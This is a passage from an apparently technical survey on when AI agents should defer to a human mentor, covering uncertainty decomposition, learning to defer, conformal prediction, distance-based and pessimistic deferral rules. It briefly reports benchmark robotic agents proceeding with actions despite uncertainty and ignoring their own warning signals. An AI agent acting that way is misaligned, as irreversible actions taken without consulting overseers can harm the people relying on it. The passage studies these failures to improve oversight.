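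In either case, the designer needs the mentor's error rate on each kind of input. An average over all inputs would have given the wrong decision for the blurred scans, where the mentor does little better than the agent. Estimating these rates requires a record of the mentor's answers and the true outcomes. If the mentor supplied the training labels, the agent learns to predict the mentor's answers. An agent trained by someone who always mistakes foxes for cats will confidently label foxes as cats and will not ask for help.

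### Answers that the agent can use again

So far the agent has used the mentor's answer for only one decision. If the agent will face the same coin many times and the mentor tells it the bias once, an agent with a flat belief about the bias expects to gain 0.25 on every later call. If asking lowers its payoff by 2, asking is worthwhile once it expects more than eight calls. If the agent knows the coin is fair, the gain is zero for any number of calls. Here the right quantity for deciding whether to ask is the epistemic part multiplied by the number of decisions the answer will improve.

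*One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the formal study of the value of information to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments, which Dennis Lindley and Morris DeGroot extended to general estimation and decision problems. In their terms, the value of an answer is how much it lowers the expected loss of the best action. This depends on both the content of the answer and the agent's belief.

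Suppose the mentor reports only how the present toss landed. This saves the agent 0.5 on the present call whenever its average prediction is 50%, so for that call a total-uncertainty score is correct. The effect on later calls varies widely:

| Belief about the chance of heads | Saving on each later call if the mentor reports one outcome | Saving if the mentor reveals the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 50% | 0 | 0 |
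| Either 40% or 60% | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Any value equally likely | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| Either 0% or 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the agent sees every outcome after its call, it learns nothing extra from the report, and the later savings do not count in favor of asking. An agent that values questions for what it learns from them has to compare the answer with the data it would receive anyway.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example where that free data is useless. All the training inputs are of one kind, A, and their labels are fair coin flips. Inputs of another kind, B, all have the same label, set by a single hidden coin flip. For an input of kind B, the agent has 1 bit of mutual information and no aleatoric uncertainty. No amount of A data changes this, but one labelled example of B reduces the mutual information to zero.

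In the example, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, mutual information, conflicts with its usual definition as the part that more training data removes. Young proves that no way of classifying uncertainty can satisfy both. One could reply that the definition was always meant to include other kinds of data, but Young answers that reducibility then depends on where the data come from. Young proposes three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty that more of the same data reduces, and uncertainty that only data from a different source reduces. Uncertainty of the third kind is the best reason to consult a mentor, because waiting for more experience will not reduce it.

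Ensembles may miss this kind of doubt. In a noisy version of the example, B labels match the hidden flip 90% of the time, and the true mutual information is 0.368 nats. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem, and their estimate of the mutual information fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because each network had learned the same prediction of 50%. A mentor who knew the flip would lower the agent's error rate from 50% to 10%, but an agent that relied on the ensemble's disagreement would not ask for help.

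That collapse occurs when training leads all the networks to the best average forecast. When the training data don't determine the prediction, ensemble members can disagree, but the size of the disagreement may be arbitrary. For a simple linear model with more weights than examples, Young shows that the variance between members, which is the reported uncertainty, is proportional to the square of the scale of their random starting weights. The engineer who chooses that scale would therefore partly decide how often the agent asks for help.

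### Actions that cannot be undone

*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) observes that a slightly uncertain action may be worth trying if it is reversible, while the same uncertainty may be unacceptable if the action is irreversible. The expected-loss rule accounts for this through the size of the loss. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder to free disk space, there is a 2% chance that someone needs the folder, and asking the mentor would take six minutes (0.1 hours) of the mentor's time. With a backup, a mistake would lose an hour of work, so the expected loss is 0.02 hours, which is too small to justify asking. Without a backup, a mistake would lose 500 hours, so the expected loss is 10 hours and asking is justified.

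Here too, whether the split matters depends on what the mentor knows. Suppose that keeping the folder would delay a project by 20 hours, so the agent prefers to delete it if it can't ask. A mentor who knows whether anyone needs the folder would lower the expected loss by 9.6 hours, to 0.4, and the agent can calculate this from its averaged 2% alone.

If the mentor knows only the true risk, the gain from asking depends on how the models disagree. If ten models all put the risk at 2%, the mentor has nothing to add and the gain is zero. If nine models put it at 0% and one at 20%, the average is still 2%, but the gain is 8 hours, because the mentor can tell the agent to keep the folder if the risk is really 20%. Under zero-one loss, the epistemic part is zero in both cases, since every model predicts that the folder won't be needed. A designer who used that score would miss the disagreement that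 makes asking worthwhile. When the possible harms are large, the split has to use the actual losses, and a minority of the candidate models can determine the result.

The gain from asking also depends on timing. Once the agent has deleted the folder, the chance that someone needed it is still 2%, but the gain has fallen from 9.6 hours to zero because a question can no longer prevent the loss. Lin and colleagues conclude that a threshold on the risk of failure is optimal only if the benefit of intervening rises and falls with that risk, which need not be true of an agent that takes many steps. They also describe the choice of when to ask as a stopping problem. If the agent waits, it may learn that it doesn't need help, for example by searching for links to the folder, but each irreversible step it takes meanwhile reduces what the mentor can still save.

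An agent of this kind therefore needs to estimate, at every step, its expected loss over the rest of the task if it asks now and if it does not. A good uncertainty estimate is one input to that comparison, and the agent must also use the result. Lin and colleagues report that robotic agents in a benchmark went ahead despite uncertainty about what they saw and about the physical situation. They suggest that a model may produce a relevant warning signal that the part of the system that chooses actions does not use.

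## Deference rules that do without the decomposition

The expected-loss rule for asking compares the agent's loss with the mentor's, and neither is an epistemic score. A designer can therefore train the agent to make this comparison from records of the mentor's answers. Alternatively, the designer can replace the comparison with a condition that is easier to check, such as whether several actions remain plausible or whether the mentor has handled a similar case.

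### Learning when to hand over

David Madras and colleagues formulated the first approach in 2018 under the name "learning to defer". *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, by Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag, gave it a loss that later papers build on. The designer needs past cases that record both the true label $y$ and the mentor's answer $m$. The classifier gets one extra output, which means "ask the mentor". Let $s_k$ be the softmax value for class $k$ and $s_\perp$ the value for asking. The loss for one case is

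$$-\log s_y-[m=y]\,\log s_\perp,$$

where $[m=y]$ is 1 if the mentor was right and 0 otherwise. A case that the mentor got wrong raises only the output for the correct class, while a case that the mentor got right also raises the output for asking. Let $\eta_k$ be the true probability of class $k$ for an input and $P$ the probability that the mentor answers correctly. The average loss is then lowest at

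$$s_k=\frac{\eta_k}{1+P},\qquad s_\perp=\frac{P}{1+P},$$

so the network asks exactly when the mentor is more likely to be right than the agent's best guess.

This version has no penalty for deferring. A more general loss, $-\sum_i(c_{\max}-c_i)\log s_i$, weights each choice $i$ by how far its penalty $c_i$ falls below the largest penalty, $c_{\max}$. In the earlier scan example, a network trained this way would classify the blurred scans itself and defer on the sharp but unusual ones, as the expected-loss rule requires. It would do so without estimating either kind of uncertainty separately.

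Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising their 2020 loss gives the best possible rule if the data are unlimited and the network can represent any function. According to *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), later work showed that with a restricted model class, the loss can miss a classifier and deferral rule that together make no errors, even when the class contains them.

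Multiplying the label term by a constant $\alpha$ below 1 whenever the mentor was right can help a limited model, because training then gives more weight to the cases the mentor gets wrong. In simulations with linear models, $\alpha=0$ raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points over a method that trains separate confidence estimates for the agent and the mentor, whereas $\alpha=1$ only matched that method. But the constant also distorts the deferral rule. Suppose the agent's best guess is right 80% of the time and the mentor is right 60% of the time, independently of the label. With $\alpha=0.5$, the best class gets a weight of $0.8\times(0.6\times0.5+0.4)=0.56$ and asking gets 0.6, so the agent defers to the mentor even though the mentor is less accurate.

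The method helped most when data were scarce. In one test on CIFAR-10, a simulated mentor was always right on five of the ten classes and guessed on the others. With 2,000 training images, the agent and mentor together reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the separate confidence estimates. In a second test, the mentor was a simulated average annotator from CIFAR-10H who was 95.2% accurate. The combined accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for the confidence method. But the agent handed over 48% of the images, compared with 21% for the confidence method, and the experiment included no penalty for handing over images.

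Mozannar and Sontag also tried the 2018 loss on CIFAR-10, and the network learned never to defer. Its loss on the training images fell towards zero while the mentor's stayed constant, so deferring appeared to have no benefit. An agent that compares the mentor's record with its own performance on memorised cases will make the same mistake.

Later papers such as *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) and *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) extend the method to several experts. The first distinguishes training the predictor and the deferral rule together from adding a deferral rule to a finished predictor. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) lets the experts change. In these methods, as with evidential losses, training does not determine the "ask" output on inputs unlike the recorded cases.

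### Asking when several options remain

If the designer has no record of the mentor's answers, the agent can compare its own probability of error with a threshold, as in Chow's rule. This requires calibrated probabilities, and Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki note that calibration adjustments made after training are known to degrade when the inputs change. Conformal prediction instead sets the threshold from held-out cases, which guarantees a success rate even if the probabilities are wrong.

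*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction in KnowNo, a system for robots whose plans come from a language model. The model proposes four next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds option E for "an option not listed here". The model then chooses among the letters, and its probability for each letter is that option's score. Before deployment, the designers mark the right option in each of 400 scenarios and record the probability the model gave it.

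Suppose they want to keep the right option 85% of the time. They sort the 400 recorded probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 341st as the cutoff. In a new scenario, the robot discards every option below the cutoff. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The guarantee assumes that the new scenario comes from the same source as the other 400. The probability the model assigns to its right option is then equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 341/401, or 85%, chance of being in the top 341. If the model's probabilities are poor, the cutoff is low, so more options survive and the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E, but the robot still met its target.

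The 85% is an average over all the sets of 400 scenarios the designers might have collected. For 1% of those sets, the true rate is below about 81%. To be 99% sure of reaching 85%, the designers have to aim for about 89% when they choose the cutoff. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each calibration scenario by the lowest probability the model gave to the right option at any step. A cutoff that keeps this option also keeps the right option at every other step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

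The researchers tested the multi-step version on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, with a target of 75%. The comparison method keeps the most probable options until their probabilities add up to a fixed total. They tuned that total to give the same planning success.

| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with a question | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
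| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Fixed total probability | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never asks | 38% | 0% | 0% |

The first two methods had 50 trials each, so the number of tasks they completed differs by only one. KnowNo's advantage is that it asked less often, although it still asked at least once in nearly every trial.

The guarantee assumes that the person always answers the robot's questions correctly, so it ignores the cases the epistemic–aleatoric split was meant to identify, where asking doesn't help. For a fair coin, a rule that must keep the right side 85% of the time has to keep both sides, so the robot would ask about every toss, just as it would with a threshold on total uncertainty. In Ren and colleagues' tests, the questions were useful because they were about what the person wanted, such as which bowl to put in the microwave.

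The success rate is also an average over scenarios. If the robot always fails in a rare kind of scenario that makes up 10% of cases, it can still reach 85% by succeeding in 94.4% of the rest. If the rare kind later makes up 30% of cases, the success rate falls to 66%. The rule would not detect this change, because the language model may be confident about the wrong option in the unfamiliar cases.

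### Asking when the mentor has not covered a similar case

Measuring distance from earlier cases is a direct way to detect such changes. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can make irreparable mistakes. In each round, an action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes this probability and learns only from what a mentor does when asked. It aims to be nearly as safe as the mentor over all $T$ rounds while asking for help in a share of them that shrinks as $T$ grows.

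They first prove that this is impossible in general. In their construction, the possible inputs are divided into many sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help in the next. An agent that asks the mentor too rarely to cover the sections has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but over many rounds the risks compound until catastrophe is almost certain, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

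The agent can succeed under two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is learnable in the usual sense, and the mentor's choices must carry over between similar inputs. Let $\pi(x)$ be the mentor's action for input $x$, and $\mu(x,a)$ the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe there. The second assumption, local generalisation, is that for some constant $L$

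$$\big|\mu(x,\pi(x))-\mu(x,\pi(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

In each round, a standard learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent finds the nearest earlier input for which the mentor chose that action. If the distance exceeds a threshold $r$, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also sometimes asks at random so that the learning algorithm keeps improving. A wrong action that passes the distance test adds a risk of at most $Lr$. The total extra risk is therefore at most $Lr$ times the number of mistakes, which the learning algorithm keeps small.

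*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that collect rewards in an environment where some moves are irreversible. The agent and the mentor start in the same state, and each one's later states depend on its own actions. The agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking both tend to zero. If inputs have $n$ dimensions, both are bounded after $T$ steps by $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The table gives the value of $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ for a million steps.

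| Dimensions $n$ | Factor at a million steps | Increase in $T$ needed to halve the factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 16 times |
| 10 | 0.53 | 4.2 million times |
| 100 | 0.93 | about $6\times10^{60}$ times |

With many dimensions, the bound allows the agent to ask at almost every step. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" in this case and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest an initial dataset could greatly reduce the number of questions.

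The assumption about distance is also demanding. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray that measures 3 mm in one patient and 3.1 mm in another. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, the representation has to place these cases far apart. The agent does not have to know the representation, but it must be able to compute distances in it exactly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unusual inputs, which nobody has. Feature collapse, which Shen and colleagues saw in posterior networks, would make a new case look like one the mentor had approved.

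*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compares 23 methods for deciding when an agent should ask an expert for help, in 19 environments that include video games and robot manipulation. The agents had mastered a set of training tasks and then faced changed ones, where they could ask a simulated expert at a penalty. One method, Deep SVDD, has the agent ask when an input lies far from the centre of the training data in a learned feature space. Rules that use the agent's own action scores, such as the gap between its two most likely actions, clearly beat Deep SVDD in 10 environments. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random with a tuned frequency beat more elaborate rules in several.

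These results show that a practical measure of distance can be less useful than the agent's own confidence. They do not test the rule Plaut and his coauthors propose, because Deep SVDD ignores whether the mentor approved the proposed action in similar situations. Danesh and colleagues attribute much of the weakness to using a single threshold. A neural network trained to decide when to ask, with access to the test conditions, did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments. A designer would not have that access in advance, so this result shows only how much room for improvement there is.

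### Planning for the worst plausible model

An agent can also act on its ignorance without measuring it. Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that keeps a set of world models and updates the probability of each from experience. The agent selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a threshold $\beta$, and values each plan by its worst expected result among them. It defers to a mentor when an estimate of what the mentor would achieve exceeds the worst case for its own best plan by more than a random margin.

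In the folder example, deleting a folder that someone needs would lose 500 hours of work, and keeping the folder would delay a project by 20 hours. Suppose the agent gives a 95% probability to a model in which nobody needs the folder, and 5% to one in which there is a 20% chance that someone does. Averaged over both models, deleting has an expected loss of 5 hours, so an agent that uses the average would delete the folder. With $\beta=0.9$, the worst-case agent considers only the first model and also deletes it. With $\beta=0.99$, it considers both, and deleting has a worst-case expected loss of 100 hours, so it keeps the folder, or asks the mentor if it expects the mentor to do better than a 20-hour delay. If the risk were 1% in every model, the average and worst-case expected losses would both be 5 hours, and the agent would delete the folder at any $\beta$.

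Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent has a high probability of never causing a kind of event that has not happened before. With enough pessimism, the agent's set of plausible models includes one that matches all past experience but predicts disaster after the new event, and the agent avoids plans that would be bad in that model. They also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor it can defer to, while its probability of deferring tends to zero. These are theorems about an idealised agent and have not been tested in experiments.

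The proofs require a class of models that is rich enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out that Bayesian methods of asking for help need a prior that contains the true world model and a posterior that a computer can calculate or approximate. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues add that the performance guarantee compares the agent with the mentor only from the agent's current situation onwards. An agent that has already made an irreparable mistake could satisfy it by doing as well as the mentor could from there. The result on new events covers some of these mistakes, but not those that resemble past events.

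Cohen and Hutter, with Neel Nanda, later applied the same caution to imitation. Their imitator considers several plausible models of the mentor and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the mentor. Suppose one model gives the mentor a 90% chance of turning left and another gives 60%. The imitator turns left with probability 60%, turns right with probability 10%, and asks the remaining 30% of the time. If both models put the chance of turning left at 50%, no probability remains, so the imitator never asks even though the next turn is unpredictable, which is the behaviour users wanted from an epistemic score.

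In practice, a small ensemble would have to stand in for the set of models, so the rule would miss any uncertainty the ensemble fails to capture. In Young's example, all eight networks had learned the same 50% prediction, so the worst case equalled the average and the agent would not ask.

### Which rules still measure ignorance

| Rule | When the agent asks | Guarantee | Assumption most at risk | Inputs unlike the data |
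|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned deferral | The "ask" output is the largest | Best possible rule, given unlimited data and a flexible network | Recorded cases represent future ones | No protection |
| Conformal prediction | The number of surviving options is not one | Chosen success rate, on average | New scenarios come from the same source, and the person knows the answer | Guarantee no longer holds |
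| Distance | The mentor has not chosen the proposed action in a similar case | Extra risk over the mentor's tends to zero | Distances reflect the differences that matter | Asks if the distance is large |
| Worst case over models | The mentor's estimated result beats the worst case of the agent's plan | High probability of no unprecedented event, and eventual performance at least as good as the mentor's | The set of models is rich enough | Asks if plausible models disagree |

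Learned deferral and conformal prediction need no estimate of epistemic uncertainty, but they can fail without warning on new kinds of input. The distance and worst-case rules can respond to such inputs because they do estimate epistemic uncertainty, though they don't call it that. Distance is a proxy for how little the mentor's past answers reveal about the present case, the set of plausible models is a form of credal set, and the imitator's leftover probability is a score for disagreement between models. A threshold set entirely from past cases gives no information about cases unlike them, so an agent that must handle novel cases needs some measure of novelty.

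A designer can therefore use a learned rule or a calibrated threshold to decide when to defer on familiar inputs, since Hofman and colleagues show that total uncertainty is the right basis for rejecting predictions. An epistemic score can be a second trigger for inputs that look unfamiliar. Mutual information from an ensemble is a reasonable choice, because it was the best of their three epistemic scores at detecting unusual images. An evidential score could also work if it detected unusual inputs well.

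The score could also be an extra input to the learned deferral rule. Its weight would then be learned from the training data, so its scale would hardly matter. But Danesh and colleagues found that, in 15 of 19 environments, deferral rules worked better when they had the raw observations than when they had only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. This suggests that signals from inside the agent should be used alongside the observations.

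The second trigger is worth having if it prevents more loss than its false alarms add. The earlier agent handles 10,000 inputs a day and refers 5% of familiar inputs and 80% of unusual ones. Suppose each question has a penalty of 0.03, a wrong action has a loss of 1, and asking brings no benefit on familiar inputs. The unnecessary questions then add about 15 to the loss each day. If the mentor's error rate on unusual inputs is 50 percentage points lower than the agent's, each unusual input the trigger catches reduces the expected loss by 0.47, so about 40 unusual inputs a day are enough to offset the unnecessary questions. If a wrong action on an unusual input has a loss of 500 instead, about one such input every ten days is enough.
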